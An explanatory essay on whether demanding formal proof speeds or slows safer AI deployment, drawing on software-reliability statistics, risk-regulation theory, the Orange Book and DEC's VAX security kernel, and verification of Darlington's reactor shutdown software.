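# Does demanding formal proof slow or speed the deployment of safer AI?

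## What formal proof shows, and why demanding it might slow or speed safer systems

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that software, hardware or a model of a physical system behaves as its designers intended. A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. A formal proof is a derivation, usually checked step by step by a computer, showing that the system meets the specification in every case the proof's assumptions cover, whereas testing checks only a sample of cases.

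Governments and safety regulators have sometimes required such proofs before a system could be used, and some AI researchers now want the same rule for powerful AI. Their proposals typically add a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a gatekeeper, which blocks any output that lacks a valid proof of safety. Critics reply that the demand would delay systems safer than those now in use and push builders and users toward unverified systems. Both sides say they want safety, but they disagree about how valuable a proof is and what people would do while waiting for one.

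### A proof about a drug pump

Suppose a hospital pump must not give a patient more than 10 units of a drug in any hour. A small program receives two whole numbers: `given`, the units already delivered in that hour, and `request`, the units a nurse has asked for. It returns the number of units to deliver now.

```
if given + request <= 10 then return request
else return 10 - given
```

The specification's assumption is that `given` lies between 0 and 10 and that `request` is not negative. Its promise is that the returned amount is not negative and that `given` plus the returned amount never exceeds 10.

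The proof has two cases. If `given + request` is at most 10, the program returns `request`, which we assume is not negative, and the total stays within 10. Otherwise the program returns `10 - given`, which is not negative because `given` is at most 10, and the total is exactly 10. These cases cover every permitted input, so we know the promise holds for all of them without running the program.

The proof is valid, but the pump could still kill someone because the proof treats numbers as having no upper limit. Many processors store a whole number in 32 bits, and the largest such number with a sign is 2,147,483,647. On common hardware, adding 5 to that number gives a large negative one. So if `given` is 5 and a faulty keypad sends 2,147,483,647 as the request, the sum is below 10, the check succeeds, and the program orders more than two billion units. A tester who tried every request from zero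 to a million would have found nothing wrong. A proof tool that models 32-bit arithmetic would reject the first case of the proof, and the programmer would then rewrite the check as `request <= 10 - given`, which cannot overflow.

The trusted base is everything a proof relies on without proving. Here it includes the proof checker, the model of the processor's arithmetic, the compiler that turns the program into machine code, the device that counts the units already given, and the specification itself. A program that always returned 0 would satisfy this specification but leave the patient untreated. If the right limit for a child is 2 units, the proof shows only that the pump stays within a limit that is wrong for that child.

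Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, divided these weaknesses into two kinds. First, a person or a tool may make a mistake in the proof, though they expected better techniques to make such mistakes much rarer. The second, more serious weakness is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the world. Engineers in other fields allow for that gap with a safety margin, such as designing a beam to hold more load than they expect it to carry. Software has no comparable measure of stress, so engineers can't add a margin in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they believed it could not yet do so for any problem.

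It is hard to say how often the gap matters in practice. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

### Kinds of evidence, and ways to ask for proof

Ordinary tests are the weakest evidence because they show only how the system behaves on the inputs someone chose. Statistical evidence needs enough tests, or a long enough record of use, to estimate how often the system fails, and it holds only if the tests resemble real use. Automatic guarantees of a single property are stronger in one respect, because they hold on every run. For instance, the tools of a memory-safe programming language prevent a program from reading memory it does not own, without the programmer writing a proof. A safety case is a structured argument, backed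 by evidence of any kind, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Formal proof of a full specification is the strongest evidence.

The ranking is rough because a safety case is only as strong as its evidence, which may include proofs. A proof of a trivial property should also reassure a regulator less than ten years of clean records would. In a report on software dependability, the US National Academies asked developers to state explicitly which properties are crucial and what they assume about the system's environment. This is good advice for any kind of evidence, and anyone attempting a proof has to follow it.

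A proof requirement is a rule or contract that forbids deploying a system without a formal proof. Under proof credit, a developer may submit a proof in place of other evidence, such as tests, but does not have to. Developers also use proof voluntarily, to find faults before release. The complaint that proof delays deployment applies mainly to proof requirements.

### Why testing runs out

The best technical reason for demanding proof is that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that some uses require. In civil aviation, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even this rate leaves about a one in ten chance that one critical system, among the many on board, will cause at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

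If a system fails at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than *r*, a tester needs a failure-free run that a system with rate *r* would complete only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rt*) equal to 0.05 gives *rt* = 2.996, so the run must last about 3/*r* hours. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, that is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years on a single machine. A thousand machines in parallel would need about 342 years, and a single failure would invalidate the result.

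In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA also found testing impractical, by calculating how long it would take to see a single failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing one copy would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with evidence. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a system's reliability and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure can expect about a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, and can claim little more. Anyone who claims a million hours on that evidence is relying mostly on prior belief.

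Two shortcuts also fail. The first is to fix faults as testing reveals them and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to appear.

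The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli pointed to an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. Programmers make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would require the long tests that voting was meant to avoid.

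Faster computers have helped a little. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that simulating very long tests had become practical, but the results are only as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer was right. Meanwhile, requirements had grown stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B, a British reactor from twenty years earlier.

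Testing tries to bound a program's failure rate. Proof instead supports what Littlewood and Strigini call a probability of perfection, the probability that the program has no relevant faults at all. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby built a design on this idea. One channel of a protection system is complex, and testing bounds its chance of failing on a demand. A second channel is simple enough that it may well be perfect. The system fails only if both fail, and the chance of that is at most the first channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect. With one in 10,000 for the first and one in 1,000 for the second, the bound is one in ten million, which neither channel could support alone. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the calculation as pure arithmetic. The hard part is justifying the one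 in 1,000, because the figures on how often proofs mislead are missing.

Advocates of proof are right that testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as one per billion hours, but this does not show that proof can. Butler and Finelli wrote that no experiment can determine whether formal verification is more reliable than voting among multiple versions of a program at such rates, because the experiment would need the same impossibly long tests. The choice between the two methods therefore rests on extrapolation and argument.

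### How a requirement could slow safer systems

Demanding formal proof can slow deployment directly, because someone has to write the specification, model the system and its environment, and construct the proof. For most of the field's history, few people could do this work. AI systems that write proofs have eased the shortage, but people must still decide what the specification should say. A proof also covers only one version of a program, so changing the program means redoing at least part of the proof. This gives a builder with an approved product a reason not to change it, even to fix known faults. Littlewood and Strigini observed a similar effect in space projects, which used relatively old computers with little memory partly because certification was slow. The limits of those computers then kept programmers from using more modern software methods.

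The last mechanism is displacement, in which builders or users move to a less verified alternative because the approved route takes too long or costs too much. A proof requirement covers only those who submit to it. A hospital that cannot buy a proved pump will use something else, perhaps an older pump or one from a supplier outside the rule.

Peter Huber, a lawyer and engineer, gave the general theory of this effect in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), which contrasted two ways of regulating danger in the United States. (His gatekeepers are licensing agencies, not the software component of that name.) Under standard-setting, which Congress mostly applied to old risks, a firm may carry on until an agency shows that it is doing significant harm. Under screening, which Congress mostly applied to new risks, the firm must first persuade the agency that its product is acceptable.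 Uncertainty therefore favors old products over new ones. The applicant also pays for the evidence and bears the cost of delay. Huber observed that if tests for a pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million, the maker never submits it to the agency, however safe it is. Nobody records a refusal, and the farmers who would have used the pesticide do not know what they have missed.

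Huber's central claim was that most new products replace something. The US Food and Drug Administration took ten years to approve the sweetener aspartame, and the law did not let it approve aspartame merely for being safer than saccharin, which was already on sale. When the agency banned a plastic bottle that leached small amounts of a carcinogen, the law did not let it consider glass bottles, which exploded and hurt tens of thousands of people a year before plastic ones arrived. Whether a ban reduces risk, Huber wrote, "depends entirely on what is left behind." He proposed that one agency judge each product against its substitutes. In a 1990 article, *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein likewise argued that strict control of new risks can raise total risk by keeping older and more dangerous products in use.

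A proof requirement is a severe form of screening. If it applies only to new systems, it also gives owners of exempt systems a reason to keep running them. Environmental law has often set stricter rules for new cars or power plants than for old ones. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, reviewed the evidence and found that such rules delay the replacement of old equipment, raise the cost of cutting pollution, and in some cases hold back environmental progress. This conclusion is weaker than Huber's rhetoric, but probably more accurate. The delay is well supported, while net harm depends on the case.

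Huber's critics questioned his generalization from examples. He asserted that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than those they replace, but supported this with well-chosen cases rather than a systematic count. Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, conceded that many new technologies do look safer in expected deaths and illness, but questioned whether that measure captures everything people may reasonably care about in a risk. They also doubted that expert agencies could be trusted with the sweeping authority that critics of existing risk law wanted to give them, and said those critics had not met their burden of proof. Huber had anticipated part of this. He argued that an agency which believes risks cannot be measured or compared can regulate nothing rationally, and that the resulting paralysis favours whatever is already on the market. His argument has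 force against paralysis, but it does not show that the new product is safer, which is the point in dispute for a novel AI system.

### How a requirement could speed them

Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, argued that analysts in the tradition of Huber and Sunstein count the harmful side effects of regulation and leave out the helpful ones. Tighter limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts, for example, cut air pollution as intended and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. A fair account of a proof requirement would also include its side benefits, and supporters of proof propose several.

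The first is fewer late faults. A proof attempt examines rare combinations of inputs as readily as common ones, so it can expose during design the faults that testing finds last, if at all. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cited, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A builder who finds such a fault during design avoids a recall, and perhaps an accident that would set back a whole class of products. Proof can also replace some testing, but this saves the developer time only if the regulator accepts proof in place of those tests. That is an argument for giving credit for proof at least as much as for requiring it.

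Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones may not trust any of them enough to buy. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, modelled a regulator that uses experimental results to decide which products can enter a market. Approval screens out some of the worst products and forces makers to reveal information, so consumers face less uncertainty and may buy more. In such a market, strict entry rules can speed adoption even while they slow entry.

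Medical devices provide a test of that trade-off. Grennan and Town, in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States, where makers of high-risk devices must show that they are safe and effective, with the European Union, where private bodies certify only safety. More testing takes money and time but gives doctors better information about what works. In their model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy that produced the greatest total benefit, and Europe would have gained from requiring more testing. This is good evidence that the benefits of a strict requirement can outweigh the delay it causes. It applies only partly to formal proof, because a clinical trial observes patients, while a proof covers only the parts of the world included in its model.

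Supporters also expect a proof requirement to become less burdensome over time. If every builder must produce proofs, tool makers will have guaranteed customers, their tools will improve, and the cost of complying will fall. This is plausible, but it depends on builders staying in the market until better tools arrive.

### Displacement in numbers

An example with made-up figures shows how these arguments weigh against each other. Suppose tested systems cause 10 harms per million hours of use, proved systems 1, and unverified systems 30, while people who deploy nothing new suffer 20. Without a proof requirement, everyone uses tested systems. With one, some builders prove their systems, some users switch to unverified ones, and some deploy nothing new.

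| Policy | Proved | Unverified | Nothing new | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement, all tested | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 |
| Requirement, mild displacement | 70% | 20% | 10% | 8.7 |
| Requirement, stronger displacement | 60% | 30% | 10% | 11.6 |

The second row is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 20, and the third follows the same pattern. Moving a tenth of users from proved to unverified systems turns a helpful rule into a harmful one. Each user of a proved system avoids 9 harms per million hours, each user of an unverified system adds 20, and each user who drops out adds 10. One user of an unverified system therefore cancels the gain from more than two users of proved systems. Better proofs would help little in the third row, because the average would still be 11 even if proved systems caused no harm.

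The favourable row is fragile too. If mistakes in the specification or elsewhere in the trusted base mean that "proved" systems cause 4 harms per million hours, the row's average rises from 8.7 to 10.8. A delay of one year in ten cancels the whole benefit if the 70% get nothing new while they wait for their proofs and stay at 20 harms per million hours.

Proof credit does better on these assumptions because nobody has a reason to leave. If only 15% of users get proved systems and the rest keep tested ones, average harm is 8.65, slightly below the requirement's good case. Defenders of a requirement can answer that without compulsion even 15% of users may never get proved systems, or that the field already uses mostly unverified systems, so a strict rule would displace less. Credit also carries a risk, because a developer who replaces tests with a proof may drop the test that would have shown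 the specification was wrong.

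## Proof as a condition of US security certification: the VAX security kernel

In the 1980s the US Defense Department tried to create a market for computers with mathematically proved security. It published a scale of security ratings, the highest of which required proof, invited manufacturers to submit products, and expected government customers to buy those with higher ratings. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), maker of the VAX computers, spent nine years on a product aimed at the top rating and then canceled it after a successful field test.

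The need came from time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. In 1972 a panel working for the Air Force found that no existing system could safely hold secrets that some of its users were not cleared to see. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that teams who tried to break into such systems had succeeded every time. The panel estimated that working around the problem cost $100 million a year. It proposed a security kernel, a small piece of software that checks every attempt to read or write data, protects itself from tampering, and is simple enough to analyze completely.

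The kernel enforced rules from the Bell–LaPadula model, a mathematical description of how the military handles classified documents. Someone cleared for Secret may not read a Top Secret file. A program working with Secret data may not write to an Unclassified file, because a malicious program could otherwise copy secrets into a file anyone could read. A system that keeps several levels of secrets apart in this way has "multilevel security".

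### What class A1 required

The Defense Department issued its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and revised it in 1985. A center within the National Security Agency (NSA) rated products against the Orange Book's seven classes. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, some of them for new versions of products already evaluated.

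| Class | Main demand | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection | none listed |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, audit records, no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels and mandatory rules based on them | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy and a more structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A small kernel and a convincing argument that its specification fits the model | 5 |
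| A1 | The functions of B3, with proof in support of that argument | 4 |

To reach A1, a developer first stated the security policy as a formal model. The developer then wrote a formal top-level specification, which describes precisely what each operation of the kernel does, and showed that it obeyed the model, using a proof tool that the center had approved, supplemented by informal argument. Finally, the developer had to match the specification to the code, but an informal argument was enough for this step. Because the proof covered the design but not the code, an A1 system could contain a programming error like the overflow in the drug pump.

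Early drafts of the Orange Book included a higher class, A2, which required proof of the code. The final version left it out because the technology was not ready. On one early project, highly trained specialists verified between two and six lines of code per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, one specialist would need between 33 and 100 years to verify a kernel of 50,000 lines.

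Verifying only the design angered some experts. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built automated theorem provers, called it a "travesty of mathematical proof" in 1985, since verifying a design gives little assurance about a program that another team has written separately. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended the practice. He argued that proofs of code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone has proved a whole system, the vendor will be three or four versions further on. He thought the main value of attempting a proof was in finding design flaws, which is a sensible reason to use proof but a weaker one than the class name "Verified Design" might suggest to a buyer.

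The model also had gaps. Two programs that may not exchange data can still communicate through something they share. For instance, one can keep the processor busy until an agreed time, and the other can note when it gets its turn. Developers found that they could slow these covert channels but not remove them all. The Orange Book's guidance allowed leaks of up to about one bit per second, which is fast enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key in just over two minutes. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z", which answered every request by reducing all users and files to the lowest security level, and claimed that it satisfied the model's basic security theorem. Whether this refutes the model is disputed, but the problem resembles that of the pump program that always returns zero.

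### DEC's kernel, 1981 to 1990

DEC's project, later called VAX/SVS, was a virtual machine monitor, a program that lets several operating systems run on one computer as if each had the machine to itself. DEC could put the security checks in the monitor, and customers could keep using familiar operating systems on top of it. The monitor grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, arranged in strict layers.

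DEC conceived the project in 1981, completed a favorable feasibility study in 1982 and had a research prototype running by 1984. Full testing at outside sites began only in late 1989. The kernel's speed does not seem to have been the obstacle. In their 1991 retrospective, Paul Karger and colleagues at DEC reported that it ran well enough for them to do much of their development work on it, and they thought it could earn an A1 rating.

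The formal work lagged behind the rest of development. The top-level specification would have run to more than 12,000 lines, and DEC never finished it. One participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the project never achieved "ideal coupling" between verification and the rest of development. Other companies had the same trouble. On one early project at the System Development Corporation, a military software contractor, the programmers won a race with the mathematicians to finish first. The mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the code, which was too late for a proof to guide the design.

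The company did better on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network. It taught its programmers the formal notation and had the proof team review their code, which exposed problems early. Even so, the proof team wrote and proved each specification about three times on average. Development began in 1984, and Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

The VAX kernel's manager, Steven Lipner, who later wrote a history of the Orange Book, canceled the kernel in 1990. He judged that too few customers would buy it and that canceling it made more business sense than supporting an unprofitable product. Some colleagues thought there were enough potential users. DEC never put the kernel on sale, so there are no sales figures to settle the disagreement.

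Some of the engineering proved useful elsewhere. Lipner called the layered design the project's biggest contribution in a statement printed in Neumann's *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2024). Lipner later worked at Microsoft and probably suggested the same approach to the Windows team, which found layered versions much easier to change and test. The kernel's code and detailed design documents seem to be lost.

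### How much of the failure was due to proof

DEC had several reasons to expect poor sales. The US government wanted these products, but the State Department shrank their market by restricting exports of operating systems rated B3 or A1, even to close NATO allies. To save development time, DEC had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers, and potential users complained. The VAX model the kernel ran on was by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones. Many customers were also replacing shared machines with individual workstations. DEC had plans to fix these problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost.

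Proof contributed to the delay but doesn't explain all of it. DEC reached the field test with its formal specification unfinished, so completing the proof did not delay that test. DEC would still have had to finish the specification and the proof to get an A1 rating, which added to the remaining cost.

Honeywell's experience gives a clearer estimate of what proof was worth to buyers. Its Secure Communications Processor, SCOMP, became the first product to reach A1 in 1985, after slow tools forced the team to do much tedious analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 and never broke even. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5% over B3. Both classes required the same security functions, so that 5% was roughly the commercial value of the proof. Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3.

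Products that did not need the proof A1 required struggled too. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, and then gave it to a security consulting firm instead of continuing to market it. B2 and B3 together account for only 11 of the 76 evaluations, against 4 for A1. If proof had been the main obstacle, they should have attracted many more products than A1 did.

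A likelier common cause is that buyers disliked multilevel security itself. An officer who wanted to send an unclassified reply to a secret message had to take extra steps to declassify it, because the rules treated the reply as a leak. Designers could exempt trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the security argument. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorized changes to data than about keeping it secret, and they had no clearances. The Orange Book combined proof with functions that most customers did not want, so weak sales are poor evidence of what customers would have paid for proof alone.

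Evaluation was slow even where the Orange Book required no proof. Lipner recalls that evaluators demanded extensive design documentation for C2 and B1 products, although the book required little, and that they decided what unclear wording meant in ways vendors found opaque. Highly rated products were expensive and out of date by the time they reached the market. Few people bought them, which raised the price per copy and discouraged other vendors.

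The requirement did not create a healthy industry of proof tools either. Tool makers had to move approved tools to Multics, the aging time-sharing system that the center used, just as other programmers were moving to stand-alone machines. Approval also brought the tools under export controls. Stephen Walker, who had led the Pentagon's effort to set up the center, complained that this work used up everyone's energy without advancing the technology. Teams on Blacker learned from practice, so there was some reason to hope that a mandate would improve methods, but here the regulator's choice of tools worked against that.

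### What the government bought instead

A1's proof requirement took effect only if a buyer insisted on A1, and buyers seldom did. One developer told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies' requests for proposals would imply that strong security was required, but that the agencies would then waive or dilute the requirement. In 1987 a government committee set a much lower minimum, requiring agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems at that level, so buyers could comply without changing what they bought.

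Defenders of high assurance blame this lack of enforcement. They argue that A1 never had a fair trial, because vendors had paid for assurance that the government demanded, and the government then did not hold to its demand. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who proposed the security kernel and became the center's deputy director, also thought that later buyers had settled for less than was possible. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell 2002) says that Multics had been more secure than the systems in use three decades afterward. Neumann likewise complains that industry and government buyers ignored Multics's protection against a common programming error, writing past the end of a storage area.

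The complaint about enforcement is well founded, but Multics had no proof of correctness and earned only a B2 rating, so its record supports careful design and suitable hardware more than it supports A1. Schell also had a professional stake in the argument because he had spent years on GEMSOS, another kernel that reached A1.

Enforcement might not have made computing much safer anyway. After the Internet Worm, a self-copying program, spread in 1988, the security researcher Steven Bellovin reread the Orange Book and concluded that nothing in it would have stopped the attack. Many later attacks exploited faults in applications, which a secure kernel doesn't repair. Schaefer, who contributed to the book, notes in his retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. According to Lipner, by the late 1990s certified products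 fared no better under attack than uncertified ones. But most of those certified products had modest ratings, so their record is weak evidence about A1.

European governments, by contrast, thought A1 proofs were hard partly because the systems were so large. They assessed what a product does separately from how much evidence supports it, so a small device with one simple function could qualify for the strongest assurance. The international Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book around the end of the 1990s, largely followed this approach.

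The Common Criteria has seven assurance levels. The lower ones rely on tests and increasingly thorough design reviews. Level 5 requires a semiformal design, written in a restricted notation with defined meanings. Level 6 requires semiformal verification of the design, and only level 7 requires formal verification. Even level 7 does not require a proof of the code. The developers of the later kernel seL4 produced such a proof at a lower cost per line than they estimated for a level 6 evaluation. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems, saying that the security benefit did not justify the cost, and kept only narrowly specified tests of particular features.

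The case does show displacement, since agencies that said they needed highly assured systems bought cheaper, more modern systems that were less verified. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later NSA project, reports that national security users chose commercial technology for its functions and low cost "despite numerous assessments of its negative impact on security." But the cost of proof was only one reason, and probably not the largest. Many of the other reasons would also have applied to a multilevel system that nobody had tried to prove secure.

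It is also unclear how much security they lost. Multilevel systems had been invented to avoid the expense of giving staff separate machines for separate levels of secrecy, but as computers became cheaper, an agency could afford to do this. A C2 machine that holds only Secret files and is used only by people cleared to see them faces fewer threats than an A1 machine shared with uncleared users. An agency that put files from different levels of secrecy on the same C2 machine took a much greater risk, and the Orange Book had judged C2 unsuitable for such use.

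## Reactor shutdown software at Darlington and train control on Paris Métro line 14

American agencies seldom insisted on the proofs available under class A1. Canada's nuclear regulator insisted on something similar in 1989, when it withheld the license for the new Darlington power station until the operator had mathematically checked the software that shuts down the reactors. RATP, the Paris transport authority, ordered a proof of one train control system late in the project, then made proof part of its next system, for the driverless line 14, from the start. The late proofs at Darlington and on RATP's first system were slow and expensive, while the early one on line 14 seems to have cost about as much as ordinary development.

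### Why the regulator doubted Darlington's software

The Darlington station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent systems for emergency shutdown. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. In each system, three computers check readings such as power and pressure, and the reactor shuts down if two of them signal a shutdown. Earlier stations had used hard-wired circuits for this. Ontario Hydro, the publicly owned utility that ran Darlington, expected software to be easier to change and about C$1 million cheaper.

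Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, used interviews with both sides to reconstruct what followed. In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle to software, as long as the system stayed as simple as earlier designs. The board's auditors later found that Ontario Hydro was not always following its own development plan, and they were concerned that programmers had started coding before the specification was issued. By March 1987 the board's staff could not tell whether the software met its requirements, and they warned that this might hold up the license. They had a pile of documents they could not review and no accepted code of practice for judging the software, though they had not found a dangerous fault.

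That year the board hired David Parnas, a software engineering researcher well known for his concerns about software in critical systems. He found the software inadequate and recommended restructuring it through "information hiding", which uses a single module to contain each design decision that is likely to change. Ontario Hydro refused. Its engineers argued that the code had a good history, that nobody had found a safety problem in it, and that a rewrite could introduce new errors. But an internal review in November 1988 concluded that the software did not meet its original design standards.

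By January 1989, rewriting the code would have badly delayed the station. As a compromise, Parnas proposed that the company keep the code but check it mathematically against its requirements.

### Comparing two sets of tables

The work needed three teams. The first rewrote the requirements as tables, in which each row gives a condition and the required output. The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible input. The second team worked backward from the code and made a table for each subprogram, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs. The third team compared the two sets of tables.

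As a made-up example, suppose the system must shut the reactor down when the average of three power readings reaches 110. The program adds the readings `a`, `b` and `c`, and orders a shutdown if the sum is greater than 330.

| Shut down? | Condition in the requirements | Condition in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (a + b + c) / 3 ≥ 110 | a + b + c > 330 |
| No | (a + b + c) / 3 < 110 | a + b + c ≤ 330 |

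Multiplying the first set of conditions by three shows that the tables agree except when the sum is exactly 330. In that case, the requirements call for a shutdown, but the program does not trigger one. Random tests might never produce that sum. Someone still has to decide whether the difference matters. At Darlington, Ontario Hydro's safety division made that decision, and the company changed the code only where a difference raised a safety concern.

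The teams did almost all of this by hand, using Microsoft Excel to lay out the tables. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 three-inch binders. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the work for the regulator, redid many of the proofs himself and questioned the company when his results differed. He called the process something close to a proof, which is fair, since no computer checked the reasoning.

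The verification also assumed that much of the system was correct. In *Parnas Tables*, a talk about the project, Kelly complained that the process ignored "real issues" such as the compiler, timing and the kernel, the small program that ran the computer's basic functions. Kelly had often worked 60 or 70 hours a week on the verification for Ontario Hydro.

### What the late check cost and what it found

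Craigen and colleagues put the effort at 35 person-years, with up to 30 people working at once. Alan Wassyng, a consultant hired for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. The formal inspection of the first shutdown system began in August 1989, and the board issued a license for full power in February 1990.

Estimates of the cost of verification differ widely. According to Craigen and colleagues, it took a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers, or about C$4 million. Kelly put it at more than C$18 million, and said elsewhere in the same talk that more than C$30 million had been spent. The C$18 million figure appears to be based on 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at C$100 an hour. At that rate, 35 person-years of 2,000 hours each would have cost C$7 million. The lower figures are probably more accurate, because Craigen and colleagues held the interviews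 for their survey only two years after the work ended. However, the regulator had helped to pay for the survey.

The idle power station cost far more than any of these sums. Ontario Hydro was paying C$20 million a month in interest, and Craigen and colleagues estimated that problems with the shutdown system delayed the license by at least two or three months and perhaps by a year. The interest for that period would be between C$40 million and C$240 million, while the change was supposed to save C$1 million. Parnas pointed out that vibration and trouble with bearings had also delayed the station, so the verification may not have caused all of the delay. If other plants burned coal or gas to replace the missing electricity, the delay also added to pollution.

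It is also debatable whether the mathematics caused the delay or ended it. Ontario Hydro considered going back to hard-wired circuits, but obtaining the equipment would have taken a year. Parnas was certain that without the formal work the shutdown system would have remained an obstacle to the license. Because the regulator already distrusted the software, the tables may have been the quickest way to get the station running. Parnas, Asmis and Madey later argued more generally, in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, that systematically comparing a program with its specification makes software usable in many safety-critical applications.

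People who did the work disagreed about what it found. Parnas said the review exposed a major error, caused by ambiguous documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements tables, saw no major discrepancies and thought the proofs mainly helped to convince the regulator. Kelly saw "no increase in safety". Craigen and colleagues concluded that an earlier version had contained safety-related discrepancies and that the developers had changed the code in a few such cases. Their account is the most believable, but a safety-related discrepancy may still be unlikely to cause an accident, especially when a second, independent system can stop the reactor.

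Ontario Hydro hired Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and the code also went through a fault tree analysis, which starts from a dangerous outcome and works back to its possible causes. The analysis found no error that could create a hazard, but it led to 42 changes that, according to Leveson, Ontario Hydro thought made the system safer. Kelly recalled that the regulator considered a verification based on Leveson's method inadequate. Nobody can now say how many of the faults found with the tables would have turned up in a longer fault tree analysis.

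Testing was more practical at Darlington than in civil aviation. Each shutdown system was allowed to be unavailable for at most a thousandth of the time, which implies a failure on about one demand in 1,000. By the reasoning used earlier for flight hours, about 3,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. The software alone would have to be more reliable than that, because hardware failures count toward the same limit, but even 30,000 simulations are feasible. Someone still has to check the results. When Parnas asked to see one test result at the station, he found a discrepancy, and the staff who processed the results by hand were several months behind.

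### The order to redesign the software

The license came with an order to redesign the software, which the board accepted for the present but thought nobody could maintain safely in the long run. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) explains that the initial license allowed no changes to the shutdown systems because the regulator feared that evaluating even a small change would mean repeating the entire verification. This is an extreme case of a proof preventing changes to the product it covers.

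The episode also led some managers elsewhere to put off replacing hard-wired systems with computers, even where they could justify the change on economic and technical grounds, because they feared the cost of licensing it. Craigen and colleagues thought that Ontario Hydro would have dropped the software at Darlington too if a hardware alternative had been practical. It is unclear whether this displacement made anything less safe, since the older circuits had a long record of use.

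For the redesign, Ontario Hydro and the reactor's developer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, first wrote a standard and kept the regulator informed as they filled in the details. They wrote the requirements and the design as tables so they could check the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. Each of these steps was much smaller than the 1989 check, which compared the code directly with the requirements. The designers also listed likely changes in advance and confined each to one module, as Parnas had wanted.

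The theorem prover PVS now verified about 70% of the design's more than 200 blocks, according to *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012). Engineers checked the rest by hand, including the blocks that depended on timing. After a change, the team could rerun all the computer proofs overnight. But the regulator would not rely on a tool that could let an error through unnoticed, so the engineers also repeated all of the tool's work by hand and kept the tests.

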